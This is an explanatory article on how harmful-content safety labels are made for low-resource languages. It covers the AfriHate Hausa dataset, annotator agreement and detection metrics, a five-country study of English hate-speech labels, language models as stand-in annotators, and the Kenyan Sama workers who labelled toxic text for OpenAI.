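# Who labels harmful content in languages where AI labs have few annotators

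## Safety labels, and why some languages have few people to make them

A safety label is a judgement about whether or how a piece of text is harmful, such as "hate", "abusive" or "neutral" for a social media post, or "unsafe" for a request to a chatbot. AI systems learn to recognise harmful content from large collections of labelled examples, and developers test them on labelled examples held back from training. Annotators, the people who assign the labels, have to understand the text, including its slang and politics. AI companies easily find annotators for English but find few for Somali, Tigrinya, Algerian Arabic and many other languages. A system that learns from too few labels, or from bad ones, may miss a threat or delete a harmless remark.

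*Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a World Bank estimate of between 150 and 430 million data workers worldwide. But for some languages, a given project can reach few people who read the language in the dialect and spelling that its speakers use online. Those people are the project's annotator pool for that language.

### From a post to a gold label

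*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of tweets in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. In one tweet in Hausa, a language of northern Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries, the writer calls another user an idiot and a villager, accuses him of lying and asks if he knows what town the writer is from.

Twitter's search interface supported only two of the fifteen languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched for posts by keyword, hashtag, location and user name. For Hausa it had 36 keywords associated with hate and 149 with abuse. Native speakers supplied some keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers for more through an anonymous form. The team then deleted retweets, duplicates and posts of fewer than three words, and replaced user names with a placeholder.

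In a pilot round, most of the Hausa tweets collected by keyword were neutral, because a word that is offensive in one region can be ordinary in another. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The team therefore added a step for Hausa and several other languages, in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive from a pool. Several annotators then labelled the selected tweets.

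Annotators work from a guideline, a document that defines each label and, ideally, settles the borderline cases. Here the labels were hate, abusive and neutral. When the team later asked language models to do the same task, it defined hate speech as expressing hatred or encouraging violence towards a person or group because of something such as race, religion or gender. It defined abusive language as swearing, name-calling and profanity. By those definitions the Hausa tweet is abusive because it insults one person, although an annotator might hesitate over "villager", which uses a whole class of people as an insult. Annotators who chose "hate" also had to name the target, such as ethnicity or religion. The team dropped tweets in the wrong language, which annotators marked as "indeterminate".

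Three annotators labelled each Hausa tweet, and the choice from the earlier selection round counted as a fourth label. The majority choice (two labels out of three, or three out of four) became the gold label, the final label that a classifier learns from and testers treat as the truth. The finished Hausa set has 6,644 tweets, of which 343 are labelled "hate", 2,336 "abusive" and 3,965 "neutral".

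A majority vote discards information about disagreement between annotators. If two annotators choose "abusive" and one chooses "hate", the gold label is "abusive", and someone who sees only that label can't tell that one annotator disagreed. Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual labels so other researchers can study the disagreements.

Some labels don't come from a panel of this kind. Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023), in *Toxic language detection*, reviewed 54 Arabic datasets and found some that researchers had labelled by automatic rules. In one case, the researchers sorted Twitter users into "jihadist" and "safe" and gave every tweet its author's label. This is quick, but it labels a jihadist's harmless tweets, such as remarks about the weather, as hate. Labels can also come from content moderators, who decide whether posts on a platform break its rules. Each decision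 to remove or keep a post can later serve as a label.

### Where developers use the labels

Developers first use safety labels before a language model exists, to filter harmful material out of the web text they will train it on. Recent versions of OSCAR, a very large multilingual collection of web text, carry automatic labels for adult content for this purpose, as Bensalem and colleagues describe. A poor filter leaves harmful text in or removes harmless text, and losing text hurts most in languages that have little of it online.

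Developers also use labels to train safety classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless, or into kinds of harm. A platform can use one to remove posts or send them to a moderator. A guard model is a safety classifier that checks what users ask a chatbot and what the chatbot answers.

Developers also need labels to teach chatbots when to refuse. Annotators mark requests that the chatbot should decline, or compare several answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those the annotators prefer. Labels for posts are a poor substitute because they reflect a judgement about what a text does to its readers, not about what would follow from a helpful reply. For example, a polite request for help in poisoning a neighbour should be refused although it contains no abusive word, while a question about what a slur means deserves an answer although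 it contains one.

Finally, developers use labels to test their systems. Multilingual HateCheck is a set of invented posts in ten languages. Its 3,570 Arabic cases, which language experts built from 716 templates, test 25 separate abilities, such as telling a threat from a reply that condemns one. Most languages have no comparable test in common use. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, made up of 242 datasets in 219 languages. Counting each dataset once for every language it covers, they found only about 25 entries that test safety or toxicity, almost all in better-resourced languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages with the least data typically had tests for one to three. The audit does not cover all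 labelled data, and the 54 Arabic datasets show that labels can exist without being included in the benchmarks that developers run.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few labelled datasets and few language tools, however many people speak it. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, use the term loosely. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that applied it to work on Chinese, with 1.2 billion speakers, Arabic, with 422 million, and Bengali, with 228 million. It criticises the term for having no threshold for speakers or data.

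The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well resourced it is. Finnish has about 5 million speakers, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) uses it as an example of a small language that is not low-resource. Quechua has millions of speakers in South America but lacks the material for good language software. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, compares pairs of languages that a standard scale places in the same class for available data. IsiZulu shares a class with Konkani, a language of India, although it has about six times as many speakers. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000.

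The survey sorts researchers' reasons for calling a language low-resource into four groups: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, existing data and tools, and how much say a community has in what others build for it. Among the most studied languages, the most common reason was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%. The problem is partly circular, because a language counts as low-resource when it has few labels, and it has few labels because projects cannot find annotators.

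### Why annotator pools are small

Many researchers first look for annotators on crowd platforms, websites where people sign up for small paid tasks, but the mix of languages on these sites does not match the mix spoken worldwide. Muhammad and colleagues could not use Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific because annotators for African languages were not available there. Widely spoken languages can also have too few participants. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, the researchers tried to balance education levels among the participants in each language, but Prolific had too few Chinese participants to do this at scale.

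For small Indigenous languages, the obstacle can be internet access. Papers in the *Zeno's Paradox* survey describe communities where elders have the most valuable knowledge of the language but may be the least likely to be online. Crowd platforms also make it hard to retain rare speakers. According to *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025), crowd workers seldom communicate directly with researchers, so they do not become long-term collaborators.

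Dialect further divides the pool of annotators, because someone who grew up with Egyptian Arabic may miss an insult in Algerian Arabic. Of the 54 datasets that Bensalem and colleagues reviewed, 37 mix dialects, and almost 60% of the 54 have no information on whether the annotators knew the dialects in the data. One team chose annotators from the countries that its data mentioned most often, but researchers more commonly reported only that their annotators were native Arabic speakers.

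Annotators also need to be able to read informal spelling. Many Arabic speakers type in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters and numerals, and people who build Arabic datasets usually discard such posts. Users also mix languages within a sentence, so annotators have to know each of those languages well. Du and Okolo expect algorithms to do badly on mixed-language text and on new varieties such as Sheng, which grew out of Swahili.

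The same habits cause errors in software that identifies a post's language. Existing tools are often inaccurate for African languages on social media, so the AfriHate team built its own, starting from a model that it trained further on text in 511 mostly low-resource languages. The team still asked annotators to flag posts in the wrong language and warned that they might have missed some. Poor language identification wastes the time of the few available annotators, though it does not reduce their number. A platform also needs to know a post's language to send it to someone who can read it.

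Money also matters, though the evidence for this is thinner. The *Zeno's Paradox* survey suggests the term "low-affluence" for languages with a small Gross Language Product, which is the number of native speakers in a country multiplied by the country's income per head. A language with 50 million speakers in a country where income per head is $1,000 has a product of $50 billion. A language with 5 million speakers and an income of $50,000 per head has a product of $250 billion, five times as much with a tenth of the speakers. A company that follows revenue will serve the smaller population first. The figure only approximates the size of a market and doesn't measure what any company spends. As a more direct example, Du and Okolo write that Facebook hired only a few moderators for millions of users in Afghanistan and removed less than 1% of hate speech there. Afghanistan has plenty of people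 who speak its languages, so a shortage of moderators there points to hiring decisions.

Projects that need labels in such languages have tried several routes to the people who can make or check them:

- A crowd platform such as Mechanical Turk, Prolific or Clickworker offers paid tasks to anyone who has signed up and qualifies.
- An outsourcing firm employs annotators or moderators and sells their work to a platform or an AI lab.
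- A research network such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, brings together researchers who speak the languages and can train annotators themselves.
- A civil-society group finds annotators among its members and in the communities that it works with.
- A lab invites experts individually for their knowledge of a country, a language or a kind of harm.
- A language model writes or labels the examples, and native speakers check its output.

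### How to read agreement and detection scores

Projects usually judge their labels by inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same example the same label. With more than two annotators, the usual method is to average agreement over all pairs, as *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) explains for medical tests. If three annotators label a post "abusive", "abusive" and "hate", one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that post is 33%, although the majority vote makes "abusive" the gold label.

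Some of this agreement would arise by luck. Annotators who picked blindly among *k* labels would match one time in *k*. Kappa corrects for luck, and the AfriHate team used a version called free-marginal kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. AfriHate's kappas range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. With three labels, 0.46 corresponds to raw agreement of 64%, and 0.81 to about 87%. Hausa, with three annotators per tweet, scored 0.75. If the three never all chose different labels, they all agreed on about three-quarters of the tweets.

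Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. Three annotators from northern Nigeria might all mark a tweet with *aboki* as neutral, while three from the south might all mark it as abusive. Each group would have a perfect agreement score of 1 on that tweet, but at least one group would have misread the writer. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which annotators' backgrounds and political attitudes changed what they labelled as offensive or sexist. Agreement also depends on which tweets the annotators see. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high agreement scores for Hausa and isiZulu to the earlier selection round.

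Annotators can also score high on agreement while disagreeing about most uses of a rare label. Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 posts into hateful and harmless. Each marks 50 as hateful, but only 10 of these are the same posts. They agree on those 10 and on 910 that both call harmless, so raw agreement is 92% and free-marginal kappa is 0.84. But when one annotator calls a post hateful, the other agrees only one time in five. Cohen's kappa, which estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, is only 0.16. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used and how common each label was.

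Readers often cannot check who the annotators were. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% of the tasks and their training for 18.7%, and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Annotators may have been trained or proficient even where the papers did not report it. Of the benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited, 16% included details such as the annotators' origin or education, and 33% included details of their pay.

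Detection needs different measures, because harmful posts are usually a small minority. Take 1,000 posts of which 50 are hateful, roughly the share in the Hausa set. A classifier finds 30 of the 50 and also flags 60 harmless posts. The 20 hateful posts that it passes as safe are missed harm, and the 60 false alarms are over-flagging. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 out of 90, or 33%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier finds, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

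F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of about 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all posts that the classifier labels correctly, is 92%, because the classifier correctly passed 890 of the 950 harmless posts. A classifier that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95% but find no hate. When there are more than two labels, researchers often calculate F1 for each label and report the average, called macro F1.

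F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, so a classifier that misses a lot of hate can get the same score as one that flags a lot of harmless posts. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that statisticians use the same formula to measure agreement between two raters on positive cases. In detection, the two raters are the classifier and the annotators' gold label. If the annotators misread *aboki* in a post, a classifier that labels the post correctly loses points.

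## The same posts labelled in five countries

To measure how much a dataset depends on who labels it, researchers need several panels of annotators to label the same posts. This is hard in a language with few annotators but easy in English. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) gave the same 1,580 English posts to annotators in Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa, the United States and Singapore.

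The team took 980 of the posts from an existing collection, most of it North American. To find the rest, it asked people in the other four countries which groups are targets of hatred there and what words are used against them. It then searched for those words on Reddit and on news outlets' YouTube channels, and kept 150 comments per country.

The 1,061 annotators had to be nationals and residents of the country they labelled for, and to have spent most of their lives there. They all read the same definition of hate speech and could answer "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". The team collected five "hate" or "non-hate" labels per post from each country, and the majority became that country's label. The team also instructed annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see the post, so the labels are partly guesses about other people's views.

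The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. One country's label differed from the other four on 25.5%, and the remaining 18.3% split three to two. Labels from Australia and the United Kingdom matched most often, on 83.7% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa matched least often, on 74%.

Any two panels of five people will differ on some posts. To estimate how much, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five, compared their majority votes and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, while pairs of countries averaged 78.8%. By this measure, nationality adds only about two percentage points of disagreement for a typical pair of countries, and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap, because the random results varied very little. But any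 two mixed groups of these annotators would have shown most of this disagreement. A second panel from each country would have been a better baseline, since the random groups mixed nationalities.

One comment from Australia refers to "special treatment" for "real abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians. It was labelled as hate in Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, but not in the United States or Singapore. A reader who doesn't know the word may see only a clumsy remark about equality. A company's classifier would learn to pass this comment if all its annotators were American and to flag it if they were all Australian. A majority vote across the five countries would label it as hate by three to two, but replacing South Africa with another country where few people know the word would reverse the result.

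Lee and colleagues also trained small language models on one country's labels at a time. The resulting classifiers agreed with one another on 82.1% of test posts on average, and on 76.4% of those the team had collected country by country.

### Culture, platform or sample

All the annotators worked in English, so the differences are cultural in a broad sense, including which local slurs people know. But the panels also came from three different platforms, because no single one could supply annotators in every country.

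| Country | Platform | Aged 20–29 | Christian | "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Prolific | 52% | 21% | 6.3% |
| United Kingdom | Prolific | 28% | 29% | 6.8% |
| South Africa | Prolific | 73% | 76% | 5.8% |
| United States | Mechanical Turk | 3% | 38% | 2.7% |
| Singapore | Tictag | 60% | 27% | 6.3% |

The American annotators were older than the others and chose "I don't know" less than half as often. The Americans all had Mechanical Turk's "Masters" status, which marks experienced workers, and Lee and colleagues suggest such workers may avoid that answer.

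The choice of platform can't explain all the results, because the American and British panels came from different platforms and still agreed more often than random groups did. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, but Singapore was also the only country on Tictag, so the difference could come from the country, the platform or both.

Lee and colleagues found that pairs of countries further apart on an index of cultural distance agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.66. The evidence is weak because there are only ten pairs and the four largest distances all involve Singapore. South Africa is the closest of the other four countries to Singapore on the index, yet it agreed with Singapore least.

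Two of the researchers also read 400 of the 692 disputed posts and judged why the labels might have differed between countries. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and posts that left out necessary information. These reasons are the researchers' interpretations of the posts rather than explanations from the annotators. They suggest that knowing local slurs would settle only some of the disputes, although understanding sarcasm about local affairs also takes local knowledge.

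### Error and legitimate disagreement

An American who labels the Australian comment as not hateful because they don't know the slur has made an error, and explaining the word would probably correct it. Two Australians who know the word may still disagree about whether a sarcastic remark about immigration is hateful. More information might not settle their disagreement, and the project has to decide whose judgement to use.

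Careful annotators often disagree. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not, with three annotators for each dialect. As a check, they included 450 comments with a clear answer, and each annotator got at least 95% of these right. The three annotators still disagreed on 34% of all comments. The clear cases don't test how well people judge borderline ones, but they make carelessness an unlikely explanation for the disagreement.

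When the researchers showed annotators 96 comments a second time, the annotators gave the same label to 93.4% of them on average. If the changes were random and independent, they would cause a split on about 10% of comments, well below the actual 34%. The annotators seem to have had different thresholds. One of the three Moroccans labelled 33% of the comments as sexist, and another labelled 55%.

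Majority voting treats errors and legitimate disagreements the same way. Suppose one in four annotators in a pool recognises a slur and labels posts containing it as hate, while the others see nothing wrong. In a panel of three, at least two annotators will recognise the slur only 16% of the time, so 84% of these posts will get a harmless gold label. With a panel of five, only 10% will be correctly labelled as hate. Adding annotators helps only if most people in the pool know the word, so such a project needs to recruit different people or give extra weight to those who recognise the slur.

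Annotators often disagree in some low-resource languages. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) analysed the individual labels on the African tweets that Muhammad and colleagues had collected. All annotators agreed on 53% of the Amharic tweets, 45% of the Tigrinya and 36% of the Somali, compared with about three-quarters of the Hausa. The Somali and Tigrinya tweets had four annotators each instead of three, which makes full agreement harder. When four annotators tied, the project gave priority to "hate", so two who recognised a slur could decide the gold label, whereas one out of three could not.

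Belay and colleagues also tried to use the disagreement in training. They grouped annotators who tended to choose the same labels, trained models to predict each group's choices and took a vote among the predictions. One version raised macro F1 for Somali from 50.4 to 66.4, and for Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, from 64.6 to 73.6. But the researchers scored the models against the majority label, so the gains don't show that the models preserved minority views. Some of the comparisons also used a weak baseline. For isiZulu, the model trained on majority labels scored 21.0, about what a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label.

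### Local annotators and outsiders

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the finding that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, but those that directly compare insiders with outsiders use well-resourced languages. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked outsiders to judge Korean comments that native speakers had already labelled as offensive or not. The outsiders lacked both the language and the cultural background, and read the comments in English translation.

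In a first trial, a student from Indonesia and a student from Germany each judged 9 of 16 comments correctly. They marked a call to "root out" pro-Japanese collaborators as offensive, but the native speakers had found it inoffensive. In Korea, "pro-Japanese collaborators" refers to people who cooperated with Japanese colonial rule, whom Koreans widely condemn.

Three outsiders then judged 12 other comments and got 22% right. "I don't know" counted as a wrong answer, so the score could fall below the 50% expected from guessing. They judged the same comments again with notes on the cultural background, which GPT-4o had written from web searches, and got 61% right. The sample is very small, and seeing the comments twice may have helped, but the improvement suggests that many of the first answers were errors caused by missing information.

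The notes did not clearly make outsiders as accurate as native speakers. Three outsiders with notes averaged 73% accuracy on 28 difficult comments, while native annotators averaged 89% across the full Korean dataset. That comparison favours the native annotators, because the full dataset includes easier comments and the correct answers were set by the native annotators' own majority votes.

Annotators from the same country can differ as much as annotators from different countries. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 English examples, built from machine-written posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the targeted group and three non-members rated each example. Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the examples, slightly more than annotators from Singapore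 and South Africa did in the five-country study, although panels of three give less stable labels than panels of five.

Non-members were more likely to see harm where members saw none than to miss harm that members saw. The exception was posts about Asian people, in which non-members more often missed harm. Outside annotators can therefore cause over-flagging as well as missed harm.

Members of the same group do not all agree either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the groups they targeted, starts from the hypothesis that agreement within communities is low for posts with slurs. Region matters too, as with the Hausa word *aboki*. For *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test posts in Southeast Asian languages, Indonesian annotators from two cities disagreed about whether some wording was too formal for an online post. They also found that some insults translated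 from English did not work in Indonesian.

Projects therefore have to decide who counts as local. In their first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga required only that annotators live in the right country, and some participants, including one with a different nationality, gave labels that differed markedly from the rest. The researchers then required nationality, country of birth and country of residence to match. This probably reduced errors, but it also excluded immigrants and people who had moved abroad, whose views may be legitimate. Each dialect group labelled different comments, so we can't tell from the results whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans would judge the same comment differently, which also matters to a platform deciding which Arabic speakers should review a post.

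Lee and colleagues gave annotators in every country the same definition of hate speech, so their study doesn't measure how much labels would differ if each country wrote its own. Researchers quoted in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages, argue that it matters who defines hate speech. Local researchers often write their guidelines with linguists, activists and affected communities.

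### Models in place of local annotators

A developer that can't find local annotators may ask a language model to label posts as a local person would. In the five-country study, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels, 79.7% of the British, 78.0% of the Australian and South African, and 74.7% of the Singaporean. Annotators in Singapore agreed with one another less than those elsewhere, but this does not fully explain the gap. Even on posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean.

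When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge whether posts were hateful in Singapore, its agreement with the Singaporean labels fell slightly, to 73.3%. Unlike some other models, GPT-3.5 matched the Singaporean labels slightly better than the American ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, on 5,000 comments in Bangla (Bengali). Three graduate students had sorted the comments into five kinds of harmful content and one harmless category. The researchers told each model to label as a person with a given identity, then changed only the identity. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its label for 31% of comments when the identity switched between "journalist" and "not journalist". The smaller Qwen 2.5 changed fewer than 1% between "female" and "not female", but its labels often differed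 from those of native speakers, with an F1 score of only about 41 out of 100 for the female identity.

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on their Arabic comments. Even when given the annotators' definition of sexism, it flagged too many harmless comments, such as religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Smaller Arabic models that the researchers had trained on the annotators' labels tended to miss implicit sexism. The two kinds of model had similar macro F1 scores, but a platform using GPT-5.6 Terra would remove more ordinary religious discussion and leave fewer sexist comments online than one using the smaller models.

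## Kenyan workers labelling toxic text for OpenAI

In November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began sending passages about violence, hatred and sexual abuse to an outsourcing firm in Nairobi for labelling. Its language model GPT-3 wrote fluently but also produced sexist, racist and violent remarks because it had learned from web text. OpenAI wanted a safety classifier to catch such remarks in a chatbot's answers and remove similar text from the training data of later models. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

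Sama, the firm that employed the workers, had its headquarters in San Francisco and staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Leila Janah founded it in 2008 as a non-profit to give digital work to people with little chance of a formal job, a model called impact sourcing. It later became a for-profit company and advertised itself as a supplier of "ethical AI". *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) cites some support for the original model from a randomised trial that ran from 2017 to 2020, in which people who received training and a job with Sama earned 40% more on average than those who did not.

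### What the workers read

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, covering sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. Most were "agents", who labelled the passages, and more senior quality analysts checked their work. Former workers who later petitioned Kenya's parliament said 51 people had worked on the OpenAI account, but that figure included people who had reviewed images as well as text.

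The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three workers told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023) reports one worker's account of reading up to 700 passages a day.

These numbers matter for the labels as well as for the workers. A quota of 70 allows nearly eight minutes per passage, and a quota of 250 allows just over two. Reading 1,000 words at 240 words a minute takes about four minutes, so a worker with the higher quota could not finish the long passages unless most of the others were short.

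The size of the project gives a rough check on the quotas. OpenAI said the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, and it paid Sama $12.50 per hour. If all the money went on labelling, it paid for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. At Sama's figure of 70 passages a shift, that makes about 93,000 labels, and at 250 it makes about 333,000. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure better. But if three people labelled each passage, as the AfriHate team arranged for its Hausa tweets, the workers' figures would fit too.

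### How labels become a detector

OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a detector that was later built into ChatGPT. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made a classifier of this kind. The paper does not name the outsourcing firms involved, so Sama's share of its labels is unknown.

The classifier sorts text into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and grades some of these categories by severity. A call to kill members of a group ranks as more severe than a derogatory stereotype about them. Neutral mentions of the group and quotations of someone else's hate speech count as harmless.

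To find examples, the team took a large random sample of the text that customers were sending through OpenAI's models, masked personal details and scored the sample with the latest version of its classifier. It then chose some texts at random, some that the classifier scored as likely harmful and some with uncertain scores. After annotators labelled these, the team retrained the classifier on the larger set and repeated the process. The classifier was a small GPT model with its final layer replaced by eight outputs, one for each category or severe subcategory.

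This method, called active learning, reduces the number of labels needed because harmful text is rare. In one experiment, annotators found something harmful in 3.4% of random samples but in about 40% of those that the classifier had helped to choose. Active learning also exposes annotators to more harmful text. In a shift of 150 passages, an annotator would read about five harmful ones under random selection and about 60 under active learning. The text that OpenAI sent to Sama seems to have come mostly from the web rather than from customers, but the workers' accounts suggest that the share of harmful passages was at least as high as under active learning.

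Markov and colleagues held regular sessions with annotators on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards. For each category, their auditors rechecked ten samples that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier rated as probably harmful, then calculated an F1 score for the annotators. They also trained models on one half of the data and used them to look for labelling errors in the other half.

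In March 2022, a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a rape victim later seemed to take part willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The labels greatly improved the classifier. Markov and colleagues first trained it on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 artificial ones, then added 60,000 labelled samples of customers' text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over all the thresholds at which a classifier might flag a text. The extra samples raised the score for hate from 0.55 to 0.84, for self-harm from 0.09 to 0.62, and for violence from 0.53 to 0.64. When the team added large amounts of machine-written text without careful labels, the classifier got worse.

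### Labelling in Kenya, but not in Kenyan languages

The passages that Sama's workers labelled were almost certainly in English. Only about 5% of the samples in Markov and colleagues' training set were in other languages, and Muldoon and colleagues describe Nairobi as a city with high youth unemployment and a well-educated, English-speaking population. The workers' knowledge of Swahili, Kikuyu or Sheng would have added nothing to a detector learning from English text.

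Hiring annotators in Kenya therefore does not mean that text in Kenyan languages gets labelled. Nairobi is a major centre for AI companies hiring annotators, yet the project did little or nothing for a Kenyan who receives a threat in Swahili. If the 219,000 examples in the experiment above had the same mix of languages as the full training set, about 11,000 were not in English, and those had to cover all other languages. Markov and colleagues wrote that they had not rigorously tested the classifier on non-English text.

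Markov and colleagues attribute the choice of English to OpenAI's traffic, the vast majority of which was in English. A language with few customers also has fewer real examples for active learning to select for labelling. Cost alone doesn't explain the choice. A nine-hour shift cost OpenAI $112.50, or between 45 cents and $1.61 per passage, depending on whose quota is right. At those prices, 60,000 labels in Swahili would have cost between $27,000 and $96,000 if one person labelled each passage.

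OpenAI tried to keep the workers from applying a Kenyan view of harm to the English text. Its detailed instructions were meant to leave as little as possible to personal judgement, and Markov and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their categories around data from a largely American context. The five-country study of English posts did not include Kenya, so we can't use it to estimate how often a Nairobi annotator would miss an American slur.

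### Why Sama ended the work

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project, collecting sexual and violent images. Sama delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50 for them. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse.

Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began. Sama's East African team objected, and Sama stopped the pilot and cancelled all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not opened the images in question, so it could not confirm what they showed.

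Four employees told Perrigo that their managers had blamed bad publicity instead. On 14 February, Perrigo had published an investigation of the Facebook content moderators whom Sama employed in Nairobi. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior staff that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The images and the bad publicity came within weeks of each other, and both may have contributed to the decision.

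Sama sent its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. Most of the workers moved to jobs that paid less, and others lost their jobs. When managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the workers replied that the project had been a way to provide for their families. In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all language labelling to focus on images and video.

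### Where the $12.50 went

| Who gave the figure | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, for agents | $1.32 to $1.44 | 10.6% to 11.5% |
| Perrigo, for quality analysts | up to $2.00 | up to 16% |
| Sama, for all workers | $1.46 to $3.74 | 11.7% to 29.9% |

Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74. It said that the $12.50 also covered offices and equipment, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders. It is fair to say that the gap between the $12.50 and agents' take-home pay was not all profit, because an hour of labelling also used some of an analyst's time, and take-home pay leaves out tax. But this explains only part of the gap. Even if every agent had worked alongside a full-time analyst, both on the highest pay Perrigo reports, they would together have taken home $3.44, or 28% of what OpenAI paid. The published figures don't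 show how the rest was divided between tax, benefits, managers, overheads and profit.

CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* also draws on documents that give the $12.50 rate. Sama told CBS News that its pay was fair for the region. Naftali Wambalo, a former Sama worker, rejected the comparison with local wages and said a company should not pay $2 in Kenya for a job that would pay $30 in the United States.

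The pay was low but not unusual by local standards. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, and the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, slightly more than an agent took home after tax. Agents had a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for working with explicit material, for a total of about 29,600 shillings. Sama gave a range not far from this, 26,600 to 40,000 shillings, according to BigDATAwire.

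The disagreement is more about whether the bonus should count towards a living wage. Sama claimed to pay a living wage, which its staff put at 27,469 shillings a month for Kenya in 2022. An agent on the OpenAI project earned more than that with the bonus and much less without it. A senior manager told Muldoon and colleagues that everyone reached the living wage once benefits and bonuses were included. On the OpenAI project, workers reached it by reading descriptions of abuse, and they lost the bonus if they moved to safer work.

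OpenAI said Sama was responsible for workers' pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling, could refuse any task without penalty and would see only limited explicit content. Markov and colleagues also wrote that counsellors vetted all annotators in advance and that annotators could opt out at any point. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said counselling sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. One said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, for groups and individuals.

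In their petition to parliament, the former workers said they had received no psychosocial support and had developed illnesses including post-traumatic stress disorder. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* reports that OpenAI called the work challenging and immensely valuable and said it shared wellness standards with its annotators. Its response did not address the specific claims.

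### Pay at Sama after 2022

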